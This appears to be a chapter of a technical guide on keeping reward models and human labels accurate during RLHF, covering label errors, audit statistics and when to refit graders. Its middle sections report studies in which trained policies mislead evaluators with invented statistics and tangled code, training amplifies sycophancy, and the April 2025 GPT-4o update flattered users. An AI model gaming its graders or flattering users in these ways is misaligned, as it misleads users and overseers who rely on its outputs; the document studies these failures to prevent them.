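Limits that keep a policy away from a grader's mistakes also keep it away from improvements the grader can't recognise. Some readers in the previous section's example still wanted more detail after 300 words. For them, a 600-word answer of quality 3 would be worth 9, compared with 6 for a 300-word answer of the same quality. A team that capped answers at 300 words would never produce the longer answer, so it couldn't learn from its labels that the longer answer was better for these readers.

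Actual runs suggest that limiting optimisation can sacrifice large gains. Much of Ackermann and colleagues' improvement seems to have come from a KL penalty that let the policy move further. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty to protect a single reward model, and it prevented some of the gain along with the decline. In the Amazon project, the final model reached 53.0% on creative writing, still below the 60.3% of the developer's own release of the same base model. Chang and colleagues note that they had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

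A fixed grader therefore suits a short final stage better than months of repeated training, in which each new policy starts further from the labelled outputs. Teams can also combine limits on optimisation with fresh labels. After version 12, Meta capped its chat model's win rate under the reward model but kept collecting labels. The limit then has to prevent over-optimisation only until the next batch of labels arrives.

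## The case that human labels are themselves an unreliable standard

Fresh labels, corrections and limits on optimisation all use human judgment as the standard for a grader. Recalibration brings the grader back into agreement with its labellers. This improves the policy only if the labellers can tell good outputs from bad ones, which training can make harder.

Suppose a company trains a policy to answer questions about long contracts, and labellers get three minutes per answer. Nobody can read a long contract in three minutes, so they choose answers that quote clauses and sound confident. Training then produces more of these answers, including some that quote clauses the contract doesn't contain. The grader and the labellers both overrate them, so a new batch of labels would agree with the grader's scores and the team wouldn't notice the problem.

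*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what a team wants, such as a correct answer, from what human evaluators approve and what the grader rewards. New labels can close the gap between the grader and the evaluators, but they don't correct the evaluators' own errors. Even a perfectly recalibrated grader would still reward the policy for exploiting those errors.

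### Which errors more labels can cure

Some errors are random, such as when labellers misread, lose concentration, or pick arbitrarily between two similar answers. If each labeller is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three labellers is right 78% of the time, and a vote of five is right 84% of the time. Random errors also cancel out across a reward model's training labels, even with one label per pair, so they mainly make labelling more expensive.

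When an answer misleads most labellers, collecting more labels makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. If each person has only a 40% chance of judging the answer correctly, a majority vote of three people is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time.

Labellers can also change their criteria, so that labels from January and March follow different rules without anyone making a mistake. New labels help if they replace the old ones, but if the team pools them all, the grader learns a mixture of two standards.

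### What agreement between labellers shows

In the main text of their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the rates at which they agreed with their hired labellers. The paper's appendix gives those figures for pairs of labellers instead (chance is 25%):

| Who is compared | Cheerful writing | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two hired labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
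| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The appendix is probably right, since it describes the sample and gives margins of error (2 points for pairs of labellers, 5 for the rest). On cheerful writing, labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more than with one another, as they would if everyone used the same standard but the labellers were less careful. On summaries, labellers agreed more with one another than with the researchers, which suggests the labellers shared a standard that the researchers didn't. This gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it fits the team's suspicion that labellers were checking for copied sentences.

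Other results in the paper also suggest that human labels are unreliable. Labellers preferred a text's first three sentences to a human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles. They also preferred those sentences to the trained policy's summaries. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, which could explain why the policy learned to copy, but it doesn't explain why labellers rejected summaries written by people. The team also warned against using the same pool of labellers to train and evaluate a policy, because training rewards the policy for exploiting their habits.

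Disagreement limits how well any grader can score against individual labels. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random then agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A grader that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random person's label 70% of the time, and no grader can do better. This 70% ceiling is higher than the 58% rate at which people agree with each other, but a grader that reaches it may still have learned every mistake the majority makes.

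### How training amplifies a shared preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when labellers slightly favour answers that agree with the user. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting policy endorses a user's false belief. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy endorses it more often by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

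where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that endorse the belief, $m_0$ is the average over answers that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all answers.

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. If labellers choose the endorsement over the correction 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the endorsement an advantage of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, $m_1$ is about 7.4 times $m_0$. If all endorsements scored alike, all corrections scored alike, and training reached the optimum, a policy that started out endorsing the mistake half the time would end up endorsing it 88% of the time. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same people would give a more precise estimate of the 55% but wouldn't remove the bias.

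Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To use this penalty, a team has to know which bias to look for.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues measured whether people get worse at judging a policy's outputs after it has trained on human approval or a proxy for it. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The evaluators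 didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

The team trained the reading policies against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on public comparisons of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

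| Task and grader | Evaluators' errors: before | After | Wrong outputs approved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the policies were trained, still using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests, and the reading policies supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

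The 58.5% figure matters most for recalibration because more than half of the fresh labels would have been wrong if the team had asked these evaluators to label the trained policy's outputs.

It is less clear that ordinary training produces such a policy. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer. The reward models never saw the story. Because the policy had little chance of being right and was not reliably rewarded for it, persuasion was the obvious thing to learn.

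Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from members of the original team, who say that cutting long inputs is common in practice. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

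The human measurements stand despite the critique, since evaluators did misjudge those outputs more often. But the critique suggests that the effect depends on whether the policy can find the right answer and the grader can recognise it. Wen and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Policies they trained directly on correctness became more accurate and, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often. Fresh labels are therefore most doubtful for outputs that labellers can't check in the time they have, like the contract answers.

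### Criteria that change as people read

The argument for reusing old labels relied on the assumption that people who preferred one summary in January would still prefer it in March. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, give a reason to doubt this. They built a tool that helps developers write LLM judges and simple code checks, and watched nine practitioners use it on a task that involved extracting names from tweets. Grading the outputs led the practitioners to change the criteria they were grading by, which the researchers call criteria drift.

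Participants sometimes wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted one they already had. Two first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. One of them twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those labels would look reliable in a consistency check but would no longer reflect what the person wanted.

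Drift in people's grading criteria may be an improvement. Teachers often revise a marking scheme after reading some of the essays, and the revised scheme may be better. Shankar and colleagues suggest letting people regrade earlier outputs, as teachers do. They doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because criteria depend on the outputs people have seen. Policy training keeps producing new outputs, so the criteria may keep changing.

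Nine people in short sessions are weak evidence about thousands of paid labels, and no policy was training at the time. Ziegler and colleagues did see something similar during training. In an early version, labellers rated outputs from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted as they got used to the changing policy. Comparing two outputs removes the effect of a general change in strictness, since it applies to both, but doesn't help if labellers start to care about something different.

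### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were plentiful and recent, much like the feedback that supporters of continued labelling want. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first announcement, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*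 (2025), a post on its user forum.

The update's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it could share the same bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

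OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much damage the ratings did on their own. A quick thumbs-up is also less careful than a trained labeller's comparison. Still, after OpenAI added fresh human feedback, it got a model that it considered worse, even though the users it asked still approved of it.

### What better labelling can fix

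Defenders of human labels can reply that much of this evidence comes from hurried or casual judgments. Casper and colleagues partly agree, and think better methods could reduce mistakes caused by too little time or care. But they also note that people struggle with hard tasks and can be misled, and they class these problems as fundamental limits of training on human feedback.

In the GPT-4o case, some experts noticed a problem that the users' ratings had missed. Their objection was vague and easy to overrule, and OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such objections even when the metrics are good. But experience is not enough by itself. Wen and colleagues chose evaluators with relevant experience, and training the model still raised their error rates. The researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' study may also have agreed with each other so often partly because they worked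 together and had designed the task.

Giving people more time per item clearly helps with questions like those in Wen and colleagues' reading task, whose answer key came from people with no time limit. The experiment doesn't show whether more time would also protect people from a trained policy's arguments. In the summarisation experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors. Chandna and colleagues' rerun offers indirect evidence that more time helps, because training with a machine grader produced a much more accurate policy once both the grader and the policy could read the whole story. But more time is expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgment, and at that rate per minute, 10,000 half-hour judgments would cost $300,000.

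Asking labellers to explain their choices might make them think harder and let others check their reasoning. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether these explanations can be trusted. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Their explanations in these cases were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

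A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label behind it was sound. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless, since participants saw only one response on the justification page and had no reason to suspect a trick. Wu recommends making people state their criteria before they choose, but the experiment didn't test this. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of ranking it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

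**Assisted review.** A language model could point out errors that a labeller has missed, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies had tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. Wu's experiments with fifteen LLM judges suggest that the model might also give in too easily to the labeller. When Wu calmly told the judges that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected, nine almost always objected. But when Wu pushed judges to abandon a choice they had made, the median judge gave in 91% of the time. Wu was testing judges as replacements for people rather than as assistants, but an assistant that yields this easily would add little if it saw the labeller's verdict first. It would be safer to have it list possible errors before the labeller chooses.

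Collecting several labels per item is the natural remedy for random disagreement, which recent work suggests is common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human ratings and finds that typical annotators, rather than a careless few, treat similar prompts inconsistently. Removing the worst labellers would therefore leave most of the inconsistency. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also shift a person's labels systematically. If so, repeated labels should come from different people in different sessions, because five labels from one tired group could share an error.

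In Wu's experiments on reward models, reversing 30% of the training labels did much more harm when those labels belonged to the closest pairs than when they belonged to the clearest ones. For the smaller of two reward models, it flipped 40% of preferences in the first case and 23% in the second. The test exaggerates the danger, because it reversed every label on the closest pairs and real labellers would get some of them right. Still, people are most likely to disagree on close pairs, so second and third opinions should help more there than on pairs with an obvious winner.

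A team can also detect criteria drift by asking labellers to judge some old pairs again alongside the new ones. The old outputs haven't changed, so if labellers consistently reverse the earlier verdicts, that would suggest the labellers or their instructions have changed. The team would then need to decide which standard it wants before refitting the grader on both sets of labels.

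## What held-out agreement can and cannot show

A team needs to know how well its grader agrees with people on the outputs being scored now, whether the team refits the grader, corrects it or leaves it fixed. Teams can measure this with an audit set, which consists of human-labelled outputs that they keep out of grader training. A good audit set reliably measures agreement at one point in a run, but researchers know much less about whether high agreement predicts that further training will go well.

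### Building an audit set

Most of the held-out set should come from the current policy, because those are the outputs whose scores affect training. At each checkpoint, the team picks training prompts at random, samples two answers to each, and asks people to choose between them. The grader then scores the same pairs. If the team audited only pairs with close scores, the grader would probably look less accurate than it is in training.

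A smaller portion, such as 500 labelled pairs from the starting policy, should stay the same throughout the run. Suppose accuracy on new pairs falls from 75% to 68% between two checkpoints. If accuracy on the old pairs is still 75%, the outputs have probably changed rather than the grader. If accuracy on the old pairs has also fallen, the grader has changed, perhaps because a refit made it worse on older outputs or a supplier updated the model behind an LLM judge.

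Agreement can also fall on new pairs because the comparisons have become harder, as Anthropic found when its policies improved. To check, the team can ask a second person to label a few hundred of the new pairs. If the two labelers agree with each other less often than labelers did on the old pairs, harder comparisons explain part of the fall. Some new pairs should include one answer from the current policy and one from the starting policy, to expose errors that all of the current policy's answers share.

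The team has to measure the grader on new audit labels before training on them. Nie and colleagues' reward model was much more accurate on each new batch after training on it, but only the accuracy measured before training describes the grader that was in use when the labels came in. After the measurement, the team can add the new labels to the training data, but it must never train on the fixed portion.

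An audit set also stops giving an unbiased estimate of a grader's accuracy once it has been used to choose that grader. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, generated 20 versions of a judge's prompt, tested them all on the same 800 labelled outputs, and combined the best three. With 20 equally good graders and 1,000 pairs, luck alone could make the highest-scoring one look about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than it is. A team needs fresh pairs to measure the chosen grader's accuracy.

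Labellers' mistakes carry over into an audit's results. But an audit takes far fewer labels than training a reward model, so a team can put more time or expertise into each one.

An LLM judge's own confidence is a poor substitute for these labels. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 biased three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description allowed almost perfect predictions.

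Lail also tested the judge on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The judge predicted how those labels would divide, and its error was about three times the difference between one half of the annotators and the other half. Its average confidence was above 90.

### Choosing a statistic

Pairwise accuracy, or agreement on pairs, is the easiest statistic to collect. Its weakness is that it counts every mistake equally. Here is an invented group of four answers to one prompt:

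| Answer | People's score | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Both graders order five of the six possible pairs correctly, so both are 83% accurate. Grader 1 ranks the two worst answers in the wrong order, which hardly matters. Grader 2 ranks a mediocre answer above an excellent one, and would train the policy to prefer the mediocre one.

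Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is most useful for pass-or-fail verdicts. If people pass 90% of outputs and a judge passes a random 90%, they agree 82% of the time, but kappa is 0. For pairs in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is just twice the accuracy minus 1, so it adds nothing.

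Mean absolute error is the average gap between the grader's score and a person's. In the table it is 0.5 for Grader 1 and 3.5 for Grader 2, so the better grader has the lower error. But if Grader 1 added 10 points to every score, its error would rise to 10 and training would not change, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The error matters more when a team uses scores as absolute marks, for example to decide whether a model is good enough to release.

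The error should also be compared with the noise in the labels. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 score the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Two of its scores for one story would therefore differ by about 5 points on average, so a grader whose scores are within 5 points of Opus's would match Opus about as well as Opus matches itself.

Calibration error applies to graders that give probabilities. When a judge can choose either answer or declare a tie, a single calibration figure can hide errors in one of those verdicts. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore check each verdict separately in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. For example, a judge's predicted chance of a tie should match how often people call one.

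### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton derive a statistic from what a training step does. Let $R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)$ be an expert's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy's expected expert score is

$$J = E_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\Big].$$

A training step changes the probability of each output by $\Delta\pi$ but doesn't change the expert's opinion of it, so

$$\Delta J = E_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\Big].$$

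Now assume that the step raises or lowers each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the grader, $A_{\text{pr}}$ (the subscript stands for "proxy"):

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\big].$$

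To first order, then, the change in expert reward is proportional to the average product of expert reward and proxy advantage. The proxy advantages for each prompt average zero, so replacing expert reward with expert advantage $A_{\text{exp}}$ doesn't change the average product.

In the table, people's scores average 4, so their advantages are −3, −2, −1 and 6. Grader 1's advantages are −2, −3, −1 and 6, and multiplying each pair and averaging the results gives 12.25. For Grader 2 the average product is 0.25, so a step of the same size would improve the policy 49 times as much with Grader 1. In the earlier length example, where both advantages had the wrong sign, the average product is −2, so training would make the policy worse.

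Dividing by the spread of both sets of advantages gives a correlation, which Ye and Benton average over prompts:

$$\rho = E_x\!\left[\frac{E_y[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}\right].$$

The advantage correlation is 0.98 for Grader 1 and 0.02 for Grader 2. Calculating it separately for each prompt matters because a grader might predict which prompts usually get good answers but be unable to rank the answers to any one of them. That grader's scores would correlate with people's across the whole dataset, but its advantage correlation would be zero and the policy would learn nothing useful from it.

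Ye and Benton estimate that measuring this correlation cleanly takes about a thousand samples, such as 16 answers to each of 60 prompts. Their experts were Claude models, and human scores may be noisier. Measuring the correlation also takes more work from labellers than measuring pairwise accuracy, because they have to score answers rather than choose between them.

The derivation holds only for small steps, and even then its estimates were too optimistic. Ye and Benton found that their first-order estimates overwhelmingly predicted gains, even while expert reward was falling. They suggest that failures such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly. A sample taken just before a collapse may contain few of the outputs that cause it.

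The correlation was still useful for choosing between graders made in similar ways, because training against the one with the higher correlation usually produced a better policy. But measuring it at the start of training was not always enough. When Ye and Benton trained new policies against graders from successive rounds of updating, all the graders had similar correlations near the starting policy. The later graders had higher correlations than the others only after several hundred steps, and only they produced the full improvement.

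### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in pairwise accuracy from 75% to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. With a new random sample of pairs at each checkpoint, the number of pairs it needs per checkpoint is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.75\times0.25+0.70\times0.30\,]}{(0.75-0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250.$$

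The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. At Lambert's lower estimate of a dollar per label, labels for each checkpoint would cost about $1,250. With only 100 pairs per checkpoint, the team would detect the fall about one time in eight. Detecting a larger fall, from 75% to 65%, takes about 330 pairs.

These figures assume that each pair comes from a different prompt. If the team took five pairs from each prompt, and the grader's successes on pairs from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the team would need 1.4 times as many pairs, or about 1,750. Labeling answers to new prompts is therefore usually more useful than labeling extra answers to the same prompts, though measuring advantage correlation requires several answers per prompt.

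The fixed portion requires fewer labels because both versions of the grader score the same pairs. If a refit turns 10% of verdicts from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points, and about 470 pairs would be enough to detect the drop with the same reliability.

### Correcting the grader's average score

An audit can also correct an estimate of the policy's quality. Suppose an LLM judge checks 10,000 of the current policy's outputs and accepts 68% of them. People check a random 400. Among these, the judge accepts 66% and people accept 58%, so the judge is 8 points too generous. Prediction-powered estimation applies this difference to the judge's average:

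$$0.68 + (0.58 - 0.66) = 0.60.$$

The result is higher than the people's 58% because the judge's scores suggest that the 400 audited outputs were slightly worse than average.

How much the judge improves the estimate depends on how many mistakes it makes in each direction. If it accepts 48 of the audited outputs that people reject and rejects 16 that they accept, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 600 human labels. A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human labels' average is as precise as about 700 human labels alone.

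Having the judge score more outputs would hardly help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that no unbiased correction based on random samples can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example $\rho^2$ is about 0.45, so the 400 labels can never be worth more than about 730.

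Their main result applies when the policy is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging, meaning that people accept the policy's outputs at least as often as they agree with the judge. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit doesn't apply to the example, where the judge agrees with people on 84% of outputs and people accept only about 60%.

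Suppose training later raises the acceptance rate to 90% while the judge's agreement with people stays at 84%. If, out of every 100 outputs, the judge accepts 4 that people reject and rejects 12 that people accept, the 400 labels are worth at most about 460. The judge saves fewer labels as the policy improves, even at the same agreement rate.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on chatbot comparisons labelled by experts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged a much weaker one. The gain can be larger if judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy raises the limit to a factor of four.

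*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects the average another way, by modeling how often the judge accepts good and bad outputs. It allows those rates to differ between kinds of output, which could help when training makes a new kind common.

These methods correct an average but leave the training signal alone, because subtracting 0.08 from every reward would not change any answer's advantage.

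Dorner and colleagues also show that the uncorrected average can be wrong even when agreement is high. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can overstate or understate a policy's score by up to 15 points. The error can differ between policies, so without further assumptions, the judge is guaranteed to rank two checkpoints correctly only if they differ by more than 30 points.

A judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy on yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge would, plus some that the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong because they contradict its own, so the best model receives the lowest score, and a team using the judge to choose a checkpoint would pick the worst one.

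### Whether agreement predicts the results of training

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, a team that included Meta researchers, tested whether it matters whose outputs a judge learns from. They trained three versions of a 32-billion-parameter judge to tell correct mathematics answers from incorrect ones, using labels from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. One version learned from the answers of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy they planned to train, and the other two learned from the answers of different models. All three judges improved on held-out answers of the kind they had trained on, and each then supplied the rewards for a separate training run.

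| Judge | Policy's average on five competitions | Average without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| Untrained judge | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% | 45.9% |
| Trained on a Llama model's answers | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| Trained on a larger Qwen model's answers | 40.4% | 44.6% |

The two judges trained on other models' answers produced slightly worse policies than the untrained judge, despite their better validation results. This suggests that a judge's accuracy on one model's outputs is a poor predictor of how useful it is for training another. The last column shows that most of the on-policy judge's lead over the untrained judge comes from a single competition, so the comparison is stronger evidence against validating on another model's outputs than for the benefit of on-policy training.

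The comparison between judges also doesn't show that agreement is uninformative, because each judge's validation answers came from a different source. When the researchers trained a small judge on the policy's own answers, both its accuracy on those answers and the policy it trained barely improved. The large on-policy judge gained about 10 points in accuracy, and its policy gained 1.5 points. We would expect both results if on-policy agreement predicts success, but two cases can't establish that it does.

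A separate experiment in the same paper used human labels. The researchers tested programs and models that check whether an answer is mathematically equivalent to a reference answer, then used three of them to train a policy.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 6% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier, a small trained model | 83% | 9.5% |
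| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 31.8% |

The starting policy averaged 13.3%, so training with a checker that agreed with people 83% of the time made the policy worse. About one in six of the answers this checker accepted in the test was wrong, and the policy may have learned to produce such answers. On easier training problems with simpler answers, all three checkers produced similar policies, with averages from 28.7% to 30.5%.

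The rule-based program trained a better policy than general-verifier, even though it agreed with people on only 6% of the test answers. The test contained only 168 answers, all chosen because the program disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, which was usually right. The 6% therefore describes how the program did on answers it had probably misjudged. A random sample of the policy's answers would have given a much fairer comparison.

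Fixed benchmarks for reward models have a mixed record too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used eight strong reward models, with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, to train policies with reinforcement learning. The trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.2, but with only eight models the true value could plausibly lie between −0.8 and 0.6. The benchmark couldn't rank these eight models, but it might still separate good reward models from bad ones. The paper concludes that a team should also consider whether a reward model is on-policy.

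Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best public reward model on that benchmark, raised their policy's competition average only from 35.2% to 36.0%. Using the untrained policy model as its own judge raised the average to 38.8%. Part of this gap may arise because the benchmark covers much more than mathematics, the skill being trained.

A grader can also choose the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, and that reason may stop leading to the right answer once the policy changes. *R-Align* (2026) compared LLM judges that explain their verdicts and found that their accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also took the judges' reasoning into account correlated with policy quality at 0.947 on one dataset. If this holds elsewhere, an audit should check some of a judge's explanations as well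 as its choices.

Better-matched test questions may also help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than other benchmarks' scores do. Its results come from a specialised task, so they don't show that a general benchmark could do the same.

### An experiment that could settle the question

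None of these studies measured a grader's agreement with people on a policy's current outputs and then followed that policy through further training. Such an experiment could start with 20 graders that differ in size, number of labels and the source of the outputs they learned from. Each would train its own copy of the same policy. At three checkpoints, people would label 1,250 random pairs of the current policy's outputs, and the team would record the grader's accuracy on a fixed benchmark. People would also score another 1,000 outputs so that the team could calculate advantage correlation.

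Training would then continue for a set distance in KL divergence. A different group of people, with more time per item, would compare 1,000 outputs from after this stage with outputs from before it. The team could see which statistic best predicted the change in quality. The team would have to measure that change with fresh labels, because otherwise the same sampling error could affect both the prediction and the result.

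The labels would cost about $195,000 at a dollar per judgment, and careful reviewers would cost more. A team could first run a cheaper version with a gold grader, but that would leave out the human errors that matter most on difficult tasks. Even with 20 graders, if the measured correlation between a statistic and later improvement were 0.7, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.4 and 0.9.

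If pairwise accuracy predicted policy improvement well, ordinary comparisons would be enough for an audit. If only advantage correlation predicted it well, teams would need people to score several answers to each prompt. If neither did, a team would do better to use its labels to compare successive checkpoints directly, though this shows whether the policy has improved only after the training is done.

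## When to relabel and which outputs to label

A team that has audited its grader still has to decide when to buy new training labels and for which outputs. It can relabel at fixed intervals, as Anthropic and Meta did about once a week. It can wait for a trigger, such as a 5-point fall in agreement or a KL divergence of 10 nats. Or it can update the grader continuously, with a small batch of labels before every policy update, which is more often than Ziegler and colleagues, who refit theirs 19 times in a run.

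### Too often and too seldom

Relabelling too often wastes money and computing time on labels and refits that change little. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the training labels recorded a model's own behaviour, so they could go out of date as the model changed. Regenerating some of them every 30, 62 or 125 training steps added 25–60% to the training time but did not improve quality, because the model had changed too little after about 250 steps. Only computing time was wasted, since these labels came from running the model, but with human labels the team would also have had to pay labellers.

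If a team relabels too seldom, the policy trains on scores from a grader that has become inaccurate. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) fitted reward models to 50,000 comparisons before policy training and did not update them afterward. The tasks, such as writing 50 words that include as many words as possible from a list, were simple enough for a program to compute the true reward. On most of these tasks, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs fell during training, at some points to close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

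The best interval depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a refit with new labels costs $C$ dollars, and the daily harm from an outdated grader grows by $b$ dollars for each day since the last refit. Refitting every $\tau$ days then has an average daily cost of

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{b\tau}{2},$$

which is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{2C/b}$. With invented values of $C = 4{,}000$ and $b = 500$, the best interval is 4 days and the cost is \$2,000 a day. Refitting every 2 days or every 8 days would cost \$2,500, so even a large error in either direction adds only 25%.

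The formula assumes that harm grows steadily. Ye and Benton found that quality can collapse suddenly, and in that case waiting too long is much worse than refitting too early. The harm is also hard to express in dollars. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of models that work on continuous data streams, notes that companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because they have little evidence about when a more sophisticated rule would do better.

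### What should set off a refit

The conventional alternative, according to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), is to retrain after detecting a substantial shift in the data. This saves money when the grader remains accurate, as the frozen judge did on the policy's changing answers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run. A trigger would probably never have fired in that run, and a fixed schedule would have wasted money on labels.

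KL divergence takes almost no effort to track, but it measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the grader is wrong. The grader's agreement with human labels is a direct measure of its accuracy, but each measurement requires audit labels. A team can therefore use KL divergence to decide when to audit, and the audit results to decide whether to refit the grader.

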